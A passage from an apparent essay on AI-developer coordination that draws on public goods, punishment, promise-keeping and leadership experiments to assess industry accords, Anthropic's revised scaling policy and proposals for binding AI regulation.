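| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Muscat began with higher contributions than Boston but ended with much lower ones. When punishment was possible, students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (correlation −0.90).

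Revenge explains part of this. Players did not know who had punished them, but those who had received more punishment points in one round tended to assign more to cooperators in the next, perhaps because cooperators were the most likely to have punished them. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including a wish to do better than everyone else and resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad. Whatever the motive, free riders have less reason to start contributing if they expect to lose money either way.

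Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are correlations across 16 groups of students, so they do not establish causation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which the researchers varied how common cooperation was. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, which suggests that low cooperation does not cause antisocial punishment but may result from it.

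The leading American AI developers work in a country with strong courts, which is mildly encouraging, but no court has authority over both American and Chinese developers. The laboratory evidence also concerns students' attitudes, and a company may attack a careful rival for commercial reasons that have little to do with national norms.

### Retaliation and feuds

In most of these experiments, players who received punishment points could not identify who had assigned them, so they could not retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) kept Fehr and Gächter's prices but added a third stage, in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people in return.

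In groups that changed every round, players retaliated against only a quarter of the 136 punishments, but the possibility of retaliation seems to have made the threat of punishment weaker. Contributions were higher in rounds with punishment than in rounds without it in two sessions (6.8 tokens compared with 4.0, and 5.8 compared with 3.2), but lower in the third (2.5 compared with 3.6). In the last round they averaged 3.1 tokens, compared with 9.3 in a session where nobody could retaliate. Each session had only 12 people, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. In the later journal article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) concluded that cooperators become less willing to punish free riders when they might be punished in return, and that groups then earn less than they would without any punishment.

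Even without retaliation, punishment can leave a group poorer in a short game, because the players pay for it before they see much benefit. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment in which Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested whether longer games would solve this problem. They had 207 people play in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. In the 10-round game, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens but lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens a round. In the 50-round game, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3.

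In the first ten rounds, people who expected to play 50 contributed more and punished less severely than people who knew the game would end after ten. Once a group had settled into cooperation, the threat of punishment was usually enough to maintain it and cost nothing. But earnings collapsed in the fiftieth round, when players could free ride or punish without worrying about later rounds.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) studied retaliation in a long game. In the experiment, 120 students in Melbourne played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Some groups had no punishment, and some had one anonymous punishment stage per round. In the rest, members had fixed identities and could keep punishing each other until everybody stopped or ran out of money. The table covers the second half of the game, when the benefits should have appeared.

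| Rules | Average contribution, rounds 16–30 | Average earnings, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous stage | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Unlimited stages, known punishers | 12.5 | 24.3 |

Retaliation did not significantly reduce contributions here, unlike in the earlier experiment. But it kept the costs of punishment high, because some players carried on feuds from round to round. Their groups earned only slightly more than groups without punishment, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten groups under each set of rules, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

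The last row of that table is probably the most relevant to AI developers. They will face each other repeatedly, which helps. But a company that loses business after a rival's campaign will usually know whom to blame and have many ways to respond.

### Letting players choose

In the experiments so far, the experimenters imposed the punishment rules on the players. A group of companies would have to agree to such rules, and one might expect people who could lose money from sanctions to refuse.

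In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gave 84 people a choice between two kinds of group. Members of both contributed and shared the proceeds, but in one kind they could also reward cooperators and punish free riders at their own expense. Bownds (2006) recounts that most participants initially chose the group without sanctions, but over time the entire population moved to the group with them and cooperated strongly there.

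*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Results in five laboratories met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. Most participants in those five joined groups with sanctions, and they cooperated and earned more than people in groups without them. Results in the other two were weaker but in the same direction. Members could reward as well as punish, so the experiment does not show that people would have joined groups that could only punish.

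A free rider in these experiments could leave one group and join another, but a developer that stays out of an agreement still benefits from it. In 2009, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl studied this problem in an experiment where players first chose whether to join an organization. Those who chose to join then voted on whether to set it up. If they set it up, members had to contribute all their tokens, while outsiders could keep theirs.

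With the payoffs of the Zurich game, three selfish players should be willing to form such an organization because, leaving aside the cost of running it, they would come out ahead, though by much less than the outsider. In the experiment, players often voted against an organization that left somebody out, apparently because they would rather give up a gain than be exploited. Most of the organizations they did form included the whole group. Groups that could form organizations cooperated more and earned more overall.

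Developers may react in the same way to an agreement that leaves out a serious competitor. They would have a better reason than the players did, because an outside developer could take the lead in AI as well as become richer than the members. Outsiders in the experiments could only become richer.

Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups vote separately on whether members could punish low contributors and whether they could punish high contributors. No group ever voted to allow punishment of high contributors. Many groups began by banning all punishment, but most eventually allowed it against low contributors, and those groups had high contributions and high earnings. A majority vote can therefore prevent some of the antisocial punishment that individuals would otherwise inflict.

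### Whether choosing a rule makes it work better

Groups that adopt sanctions may cooperate more because of the sanctions themselves, because the members chose them, or because cooperative people are the ones who choose sanctions. The migration experiment cannot separate these explanations because its two groups had different rules and also attracted different people.

In an experiment that Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman published in 2010, participants played a prisoner's dilemma for several rounds, then all voted on whether to introduce a fine for defecting against a partner who cooperated. The fine made cooperation the best reply to a cooperator, but defection was still the best reply to a defector, so a player's best choice still depended on what they expected their partner to do.

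After the vote, a computer randomly determined whether it would count. If it did, the majority choice took effect. Otherwise, the computer randomly determined whether the group would have the fine. The researchers then told participants whether the rule had come from the vote or the computer.

This second draw produced groups with the same fine, some by vote and some by computer. The researchers also knew how everyone had voted, including people whose votes did not count. They could therefore compare people who voted for the fine and got it through the vote with people who voted for it but had it imposed by the computer. Since both had voted the same way, their own attitudes to the fine could not explain a difference between them.

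Those who got the fine through the vote cooperated more. The experiment therefore found that choosing a rule increased cooperation beyond the effects of the rule itself and of the kind of person who favors it. The reason is less certain. People may feel more committed to a rule their group has chosen. But players also learn from a successful vote that many of the others wanted to stop defection, which gives conditional cooperators reason to expect more cooperation.

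The second explanation would make the result more useful for AI. If several developers publicly agreed to penalties that would apply to themselves, each would learn something about what the others wanted, even before anyone enforced the agreement. They would learn less if the government had pressed them to sign.

### What developers can do to a defector

AI developers have no punishment points, but they have some substitutes, the easiest of which is public criticism. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024) compared disapproval with real penalties among 224 students in Guelph, Canada. Groups of four played 40 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Some players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, while others could only send points that expressed disapproval.

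Contributions rose throughout the game when players could impose real penalties. Disapproval also raised contributions at first, but they peaked in the seventh round and ended no higher than in groups with neither option. Sparks and colleagues argue that people learn to ignore criticism when it has no consequences. They cite other experiments in which disapproval and penalties together worked better than either alone.

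Criticism of an AI company may have consequences that points in an experiment do not, because employees, customers and legislators can hear it. For example, Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

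This is closer to a punishment point than criticism is, because it deprives one particular company of something valuable. But the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own company's strategy, and it concerns practices that a rival could copy without losing much time. A company might publish a risk report to attract researchers, but it is less clear that it would give up a lead to do so.

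Customers can also discourage restraint. If a company delays a model and its customers move to a faster rival, the company loses money for cooperating. The customers may bear it no ill will, but its incentives are the same as those of a high contributor who receives antisocial punishment.

A further weakness of sanctions by competitors is that the punisher can profit from them. Anthropic gains when a rival loses a recruit to it, and any developer gains when customers abandon a company that it has called reckless. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) studied what happens when punishers profit. Participants received $20 and could keep it all or split it equally with another person. A third person could then take $5 or $10 from them.

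In the first experiment, with 950 people, participants were less willing to share when the punisher earned a bonus for punishing than when there was no punisher. In a second experiment, paid punishers took money from 23 percent of those who had shared, compared with 8 percent for unpaid punishers, so participants had some reason to be wary. But sharing had already fallen before anyone experienced this, and in a third experiment it stayed lower even though the researchers had programmed the punisher never to penalize sharing. Alam and Rai conclude that a profit motive obscures the message punishment would otherwise send about what people ought to do.

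The participants were individuals deciding whether to share money, and an AI company might care less than they did about a punisher's motives. Still, a company accused by a competitor can easily tell its staff and the public that the complaint is about market share. Complaints from independent evaluators would be harder to dismiss. In a fourth experiment, sharing recovered considerably when the rules let punishers penalize only people who had kept everything, so it also helps to define an offense in advance.

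### Punishing one company or ending restraint for everyone

A developer can always threaten to stop holding back, as Anthropic does implicitly in its promise to match careful competitors. But withdrawing restraint differs from punishing a defector, as the Zurich payoffs show. In the case below, three players each contribute all 20 of their tokens, the fourth contributes nothing, and each point again takes three tokens from the recipient.

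| Response to the free rider | Free rider earns | The other three earn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 24 each |
| They assign five punishment points | 29 | 24 each, less 5 tokens shared among them |
| One of them stops contributing | 36 | 36 for that player, 16 for each of the other two |
| All of them stop contributing | 20 | 20 each |

The free rider would have earned 32 tokens by contributing. Five punishment points are enough to make contributing the better choice, without disrupting cooperation among the other three players. If only one of those three stops contributing instead, the free rider still earns more than 32, while the two remaining contributors lose 8 tokens each. If all three stop, the free rider earns less than 32, but so does everyone else.

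The player who stops contributing also gains 12 tokens, so the other players cannot tell whether that player is punishing the free rider or has become one. If they assume the player is free riding, they will stop contributing too. The same doubt would arise about a developer that resumed full-speed development after accusing a rival of cheating.

Threatening to withdraw restraint would be more powerful in the AI race than in the game, because withdrawal would hurt a defector more by reducing its chance of finishing first. But withdrawal would also make everyone less safe, including the company that carries out the threat. A developer that believes a catastrophe is likely would have good reason not to follow through, and a rival that knows this may not take the threat seriously.

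Careful developers could respond in a more limited way by denying the defector something they share with one another, such as security warnings, safety research or a place in a joint testing program. That would target one company without ending anyone's restraint. But a company that loses access to safety research may become more dangerous, and a joint boycott could break competition law. Developers would also have to know who had defected, which is often difficult when companies work in secret.

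### The White House accord and binding law

The September accord sets up checks on companies but has no punishment stage. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the rest and make sure the company fixes any problems.

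The auditors report to that committee. A board can dismiss executives, so the arrangement has some force inside a company. But the accord gives the other signatories no way to penalize a company that ignores its auditor, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The laboratory evidence suggests that such moral pressure can work for a while but fades if nothing else follows.

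A company could also comply with the whole accord while developing AI at full speed. Even effective penalties would only enforce what the companies had agreed to do. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* describes an experiment in which players could cooperate with their own local group or with a larger, global one. When players could punish each other, some groups settled on global cooperation and others on local cooperation. AI companies could similarly enforce rules that protect the signatories' interests better than the public's.

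Two months later, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most capable systems. These rules would bind Anthropic too, and the company has begun to follow some of them voluntarily.

Binding law avoids several problems that weaken punishment among equals. A regulator doesn't compete with the companies it penalizes, a company has fewer ways to retaliate against a government than against a rival, and legislators can define violations in advance. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that modern societies leave punishment to the state partly because revenge and antisocial punishment are damaging. They also found that informal punishment did less harm where legal institutions were strong. Laws may therefore make pressure from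 employees and customers more effective instead of replacing it.

A penalty must still exceed what a company gains by breaking the rules. In the laboratory, a penalty of five points is enough. No ordinary fine would be large enough for a developer that expects a permanent lead over its rivals, so a regulator would need the power to stop a training run or a release. A national law also doesn't bind foreign developers, who are like the player who declines to join the organization in Kosfeld's experiment.

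A selfish company may also support such a law, so its support is limited evidence of its motives. In the Zurich game, a selfish player earns 32 tokens if a rule forces everybody to contribute and 20 if nobody does, so that player should vote for the rule, as a conditional cooperator would. Only a player who expects the others to contribute anyway, and hopes to earn 44 tokens by contributing nothing, has reason to oppose it. A developer may also favor rules that its competitors would find harder to meet.

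A binding rule doesn't require companies to have good motives, which is much of its appeal. A company that would never slow down out of fairness can still sincerely want a law that slows everyone. It would show that it wants such a law more convincingly by supporting penalties that would hurt its own business than by signing an accord with no penalties.

The signatories disagree with the administration about how much further to go. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

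## Communication and nonbinding promises

In experiments, talk raises cooperation a great deal, and most people who promise to cooperate then do so, even when they would lose nothing directly by breaking the promise. Selfish players should ignore such promises, which game theorists call cheap talk. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is an example, because it has no penalties.

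### How much talk helps

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested communication, penalties and the two together in groups that shared a resource they could overuse, like a fishing ground. Eight players each divided their tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return depended on how much everyone put in (described in Ostrom, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*). Selfish players would put a total of 64 tokens into the shared investment, but the group would earn the most with 36. Cooperating therefore meant holding back, as it would for AI developers.

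*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports the results of an experiment in which players, after ten rounds without communication, met face to face before each further round to discuss how much everyone should invest. They then returned to their terminals and decided in private. After each round, they learned the group's total but not who had broken the agreement.

| Tokens per player | Share of maximum earnings, silent groups | Share of maximum earnings, talk before every round | Decisions that broke the agreement |
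|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | Close to 100% | 5% |
| 25 | −3% | 62% | 13% |

When total investment was too high, players scolded the unknown culprit. A typical complaint was that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks were often enough to make defectors return to the agreement. Talk worked less well among players with 25 tokens, who had more to gain by defecting. Developers have far more to gain, so the 25-token results are the better guide to their position, though even these may overstate how well talk would work.

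In other experiments, meeting and talking raised cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points, according to *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015). That estimate relies on work by Balliet and on Sally's 1995 review of experiments from 1958 to 1992. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that talk raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

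### Why talk works

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five possible reasons why communication increases cooperation. People who talk may understand the game better, come to feel like a group, learn who is cooperative, make commitments to one another, or create and reinforce norms.

Conditional cooperators can use information about what the other players will do. In the simplified Zurich game, one such player would contribute only if more than 75 percent confident that the others will cooperate. A conversation that raises this confidence from 60 to 80 percent changes the player's best choice, even though the payoffs and the player's preferences stay the same.

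He and colleagues tried to separate the reasons with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in Amsterdam. Players earned 8 euros each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 12 and the other got nothing. The 334 participants differed in how much contact they had with their partner before choosing.

| Contact before choosing | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
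| None (they met afterwards) | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Slightly above 21% |
| Two minutes of talk, no promises allowed | 43% |
| Two minutes of talk, no restrictions | 77% |

Seeing the partner made little difference, so it is not the main reason communication increases cooperation. He and his colleagues also cite several experiments in which talk about unrelated subjects had little effect. This counts against group identity as the explanation, since such talk should also create some bond.

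Being able to make promises added 34 points. A promise can both bind the person who makes it and tell the partner what to expect. He and colleagues used participants' stated expectations of each other to estimate that 74 percent of the whole effect of talk came from people's judgments of whether their partner would cooperate, and 26 percent from commitment. By that estimate, commitment accounts for only about 15 of the 34 points. The split is rough because participants had no financial reason to report their expectations carefully.

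If talk works mostly by helping people judge what others will do, a published statement from an AI company is much less useful than a face-to-face conversation. Readers cannot see the speaker or ask questions, and lawyers may have chosen the words. Evidence from outside evaluators could partly make up for this, since it would also help rivals predict what the company will do.

### Why people keep promises

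*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied promises in a game where cheating could go undetected. Player A can stay out, in which case both players get $5, or trust player B. A trusted B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays A $12 unless it shows a one. If A ends up with nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one, a problem economists call hidden action. A rival AI developer could likewise be unable to tell a broken promise from bad luck.

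A selfish B never rolls, so a selfish A stays out. In one version B could first send A a written message, and in another A could send one to B.

| Messages | A trusted B | B chose to roll |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% |
| From B to A | 74% | 67% |
| From A to B | 67% | 39% |

Messages helped only when they came from the person who would later face the temptation. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which staying out paid $7. Across both versions, 79 percent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who could have promised but did not. Some of that gap probably exists because trustworthy people are more willing to promise. The rise from 44 to 67 percent is better evidence that messages changed behavior, because it compares everyone who could send a message with everyone who could not.

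The senders wrote the promises in their own words, which seems to matter. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. A company signing a standard pledge may be closer to sending a ready-made promise than to writing its own.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain promise keeping by guilt aversion: people keep a promise in order not to let down what the other person expects. Suppose B believes that A puts the chance of a roll at *τ*. A then expects $10 × *τ* on average, and B takes that away by refusing. If *γ* measures how strongly B feels guilt, B rolls when

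14 − *γ* × 10 × *τ* < 10.

When *γ* is 0.6, B rolls only if *τ* is above two-thirds. B's promise does not change the money, but if it raises *τ* from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of refusing falls from 11 to 9.2, and B prefers to roll. The data are consistent with this account. In the version where B sent messages and staying out paid $5, Bs who rolled believed, on average, that A had put the chance of a roll at 73 percent, compared with 45 percent among Bs who refused. Concern for what onlookers might think does not seem to be why Bs roll. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results from a repeat that used a double-blind procedure to protect players' anonymity.

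The pattern in beliefs could also arise because people who already intend to roll assume that others can predict it. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) switched participants' partners after they had talked, to separate a person's own promise from the expectations it creates.

In Vanberg's experiment, 192 students in Jena exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to roll. The computer then chose one member of each pair to make B's decision. In half the pairs, it also replaced the other member, the recipient, with someone from another pair. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation. Recipients did not know about it, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to expect a roll whether or not their partner had been switched. The table covers deciders who had promised their original partner they would roll.

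| Promise the recipient had received | How strongly deciders thought the recipient expected a roll (0 to 1) | Deciders who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| From this decider | 0.80 | 73% |
| From somebody else | 0.76 | 54% |
| None | 0.62 | 52% |

In Vanberg's experiment, deciders chose whether to "roll", the cooperative option, after a computer had switched some of their partners at random. Among deciders who had made a promise, 73 percent rolled when they kept their original partner, compared with 54 percent when their new partner had received a promise from someone else. That earlier promise raised the new partner's expectations, and deciders knew it, but they were no more likely to roll than when the new partner had received no promise. Because the switching was random, the gap between 73 and 54 percent can't come from honest people making more promises. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference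 for keeping their word as such.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), however, found in *Promises and Expectations* that people kept their promises more often when their partners expected more of them. They varied those expectations by changing the chance that people would be able to keep their promises. This result is compatible with the earlier finding if other people's expectations begin to matter to us once we have made a promise. Researchers still disagree about how much each motive matters, and the answer affects which commitments a company can drop with a clear conscience.

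### Anthropic's promise as a test case

The people who run a company may feel guilt, even though the company itself does not. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it cited ambiguous tests, slow governments and safeguards that no company could manage alone. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it wrote that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by then.

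Even critics accept some of this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the commitment, but that it broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between developers harder. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right. Habryka still wants the company held accountable, because Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast.

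Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the policy changed, he said he had meant only that it stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

Hubinger's defense is based on what the company literally promised, while Habryka's complaint is based on what it led people to expect. The policy always allowed for revision, so someone at Anthropic who cares about keeping their word could support the change without feeling they had broken a promise. Someone averse to guilt would find it harder, because outsiders had come to expect more than the text guaranteed and the company had benefited from their trust.

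#### When the leaders change

A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's promise is in much the same position as a decider in Jena whose recipient had received a promise from someone else. If the Jena result carries over, the new executive may feel little obligation to keep the promise. But the result probably overstates how easily a successor would drop it, because the deciders had no connection to the person who made the promise, whereas a new executive has chosen to lead the company that made it and benefits from its reputation.

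Anthropic is an imperfect test. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, had helped develop the idea of such policies from outside but did not work there when the company made the commitment, while Amodei led it throughout.

#### Escape clauses

An escape clause can weaken a promise even if nobody ever uses it. In the example with *γ* at 0.6, B rolls if A is 80 percent confident. If a clause lowers A's confidence to 60 percent, refusing is worth 10.4 to B, so B no longer rolls. A person who cares only about keeping their word is also released from the promise once the clause applies.

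Exceptions for rivals who cheat are easier to defend. Ostrom finds that many people will promise to cooperate on condition that others do, and some of them might otherwise promise nothing. But it is hard to decide when the condition has failed, because Anthropic has to judge for itself what its competitors are doing, whereas Ostrom's players all saw the same total. Anthropic's old exception at least required the company, if it used the exception, to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

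#### Promises to the public

In the Jena experiment, a promise affected only how people treated the person they had made it to. Deciders who had promised one partner were no more likely to roll for a new partner than deciders who had promised nothing. Anthropic made its commitment to the public, which has no AI development of its own to slow down in exchange, and its rivals promised nothing in return. The commitment therefore lacked the mutual obligation that holds a small group together.

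Developers could make promises to each other, within the limits that competition law sets on private agreements. A public promise has the advantage that employees and customers can hold the company to it. For example, employees who joined because of the promise can leave if the company breaks it.

#### Promises that the maker can revise

Players in the trust games could keep or break a promise, but they could not withdraw it. Withdrawing a promise early should cause less guilt than breaking it later, because people can adjust their expectations before they are let down. thezvi gives Anthropic credit on similar grounds, saying that breaking promises openly now is "higher integrity than silently breaking them later". However, early withdrawal does not help people who have already acted on the promise.

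Ostrom's experiments are more informative here because the players met before every round and could change their agreement each time. Players with 10 tokens broke the agreement in only 5 percent of their decisions. People can therefore keep a promise that is easy to revise. But Ostrom's players revised theirs together, after hearing one another's reasons, whereas Anthropic changed its commitment alone and then explained why.

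A company that drops a promise may still do what it had promised. In April, thezvi pledged to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. The company's six-week delay of pretraining in November might qualify, depending on what it gave up. If it does, Anthropic showed more restraint after withdrawing the promise than its critics expected.

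### Features that help a promise hold

In another experiment, Ostrom and colleagues let six groups of experienced players agree on a joint investment and decide whether to fine people who exceeded it and how large the fine would be. The table compares these groups with groups that had other rules. All players had 25 tokens.

| Rules | Share of maximum earnings | Share after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
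| Talk before every round, no fines | 62% | 62% |
| Fines, no talk | 39% | No gain over having no fines |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| The group's own agreement and fines | 93% | 90% |

Four of the six groups adopted an agreement with fines, and their members broke it in only 4 percent of decisions. The other two groups earned 56 percent of the maximum and had a defection rate of 42 percent. There were few groups, and each chose whether to adopt an agreement, so the groups that did may have had more cooperative players to begin with. But fines alone achieved little, so penalties seem to work much better when people first discuss what to enforce.

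The successful groups had agreed on a number, such as five tokens each, and could check the total against it. Developers have no comparable agreement yet, though Pachocki's common limits are an attempt at one. In its new policy, Anthropic relies on targets it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade its own progress towards them. It also plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. These measures should make it easier to notice when Anthropic falls short, but they include no penalty for falling short and do not apply to its rivals.

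The experiments favor a different kind of promise, one that developers make to one another, preferably in person, and state as an amount they can all check. The developers would set the penalties themselves and change the terms only together. Vanberg's result also suggests that each new leader of a company should personally repeat the promise to the people relying on it, though no experiment here has tested this on an organization.

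## Leading by example

A developer can slow down publicly before its rivals promise anything, and hope that they follow. Economists study this with a public goods game in which one player, the leader, contributes before the others. The followers see the amount and then choose their own contributions, usually simultaneously. The payoffs are the same as in the standard game, so selfish followers would keep their tokens, and a selfish leader who expected this would do the same.

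### How far followers follow

*Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006) reports that having a leader raised a group's contributions, and raised them further when the leader could exclude members. But only a minority of groups managed to appoint a leader when they had to do it themselves, even though groups with leaders did much better.

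One reason may be that leaders earn less than followers. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, pooled many such experiments and found that followers contribute about 79 percent as much as their leader. Few people want to lead, although leaders usually do no worse than the average player in a game without a leader.

The payoffs of the Zurich game show how both can be true. If the leader contributes 20 tokens and three followers contribute 15.8 each, the pool pays everyone about 27. The leader ends up with about 27 tokens and each follower with about 31. But the leader would have earned only 20 in a group where no one contributed. In a leaderless group, members would each have to contribute about 11.6 tokens to earn as much as the leader does here.

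Whether leading pays depends on how much the followers change their behavior. A token costs the leader 1 − *a* after the return from the pool. If each of the *n* − 1 followers adds *r* tokens in response, the leader gains when

*r* > (1 − *a*) / (*a* × (*n* − 1)),

which is 0.5 in the Zurich game. Eichenseer's 79 percent is not a value of *r*, because some followers would have contributed without a leader. Suppose everyone would have given 8 tokens anyway, and a leader who gives 20 raises the followers to 15.8. Each follower has then added 0.65 tokens for each extra token from the leader, which is still enough. If only one of the three responds, the leader loses money even if that follower matches every token.

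In 2003, Moxnes and van der Heijden tested leadership in a game where players cooperated by limiting an investment that was profitable for them but harmed the whole group. Followers invested about 13 percent less when a leader had set a good example than when there was no leader. The effect was modest, but this game resembles AI development more closely than games where players contribute to a shared pool.

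Gächter, Nosenzo, Renner and Sefton asked in 2012 what kind of person makes a good leader. They used the strategy method to measure how willing participants were to match others' contributions, then observed how the same people led. Groups did best under cooperative leaders. These leaders expected more from their followers, but even among leaders with the same expectations, the more cooperative ones contributed more.

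Leading works less well when members have different amounts to gain. In *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, Yu and Kocher (2020) had 236 students in Munich play in groups of four. Two members of each group received 0.4 for every token in the pool, and the other two received 0.8. Randomly chosen leaders of either type did not significantly raise contributions. When members could volunteer to lead, low-benefit volunteers raised contributions, but their followers exploited them so heavily that they volunteered less and less. Groups without a volunteer contributed very little.

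Similarly, an AI company that thinks catastrophe is likely expects to gain more from a safer industry than a rival that thinks it is unlikely. In the Munich experiment, low-benefit followers gave less than high-benefit ones when a high-benefit member led. A rival that worries less about AI may likewise feel that others have little obligation to match a worried company's restraint.

### Why anyone follows

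A conditional cooperator may follow a leader to return the leader's generosity, or because the leader's contribution makes it more likely that the whole group will cooperate. In the all-or-nothing version of the Zurich game, a player might contribute only if more than 60 percent confident that all three others will. If each of the others has an independent 80 percent chance of contributing, the chance that all three do is 51 percent, so the player keeps the tokens. If one of them leads by contributing first, only two are in doubt and the chance rises to 64 percent, so the player contributes.

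A selfish player may also follow a leader who knows more about what the public good is worth. Suppose there are two players, and each unit in the pool pays each of them 0, 0.75 or 1.5 units with equal probability. Only the leader knows which. A follower who has learned nothing expects 0.75 back for each unit and keeps the money. But if the leader contributes whenever the return is above zero, the follower can infer from a contribution that the return is 0.75 or 1.5, or 1.125 on average, so following is profitable. The leader then has a selfish reason to contribute even when the return is 0.75, because the follower will contribute too and the leader will get back 1.5 units for the one they put in.

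Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund tested this idea in 2007. Leading raised contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the return, but didn't change total contributions when both players knew it. They concluded that people in their game followed because of what the leader's contribution revealed about the return, not out of reciprocity. That can't be the whole explanation elsewhere, since leaders in the experiments by Güth and colleagues raised contributions without knowing anything their followers didn't.

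A developer that stops after seeing something alarming in an unreleased model gives its rivals a reason to worry about their own models. Stopping is more convincing than a warning because the developer gives up more by doing it. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 came after incidents with its own models, so they may have given rivals such a reason, although rivals could have concluded only that OpenAI's safeguards were weak. Rivals could learn less about the danger from Anthropic's later delay, because Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

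Followers may also respond to rewards and penalties, and Eichenseer found that leading by example works better in groups that have them. Amodei's case for what he calls a "Race to the Top" relies heavily on such pressure. In his account, Anthropic develops safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes other companies to match them. Its published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that a race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he acknowledges "a real tension" because being in the lead gives a company more power to raise the others' standards but also speeds up the field.

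In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei concedes that leading by example still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race for the lead. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which could mislead other companies about what candidates care about.

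Leaders in laboratory experiments set an example with a single number, so followers know exactly what to copy. A company that publishes its safety research and also releases the year's most capable model sets two examples, and its rivals' investors will probably care more about the model release.

### When going first lets others do less

In the Zurich game, a follower's token earns the same return however much the leader has given. Hal Varian showed in 1994 that going first can reduce the total when each extra contribution is instead worth less than the one before. Suppose one company would pay for 10 units of safety research on its own and another would pay for 8, and that research by either helps both equally. If they decide at the same time, the keener company pays for all 10 units and the other pays for none. If the keener company can commit first, it can refuse to pay, knowing that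 the other will then buy 8 units, which leaves it with two fewer units of research but saves it the cost of 10.

Gächter and the same three colleagues tested Varian's model in 2010. As the model predicted, players contributed less in total when they moved in turn than when they moved at the same time. But some second movers refused to make up for a first mover's low contribution, even though doing so would have earned them more. That made first movers more generous than the model predicted.

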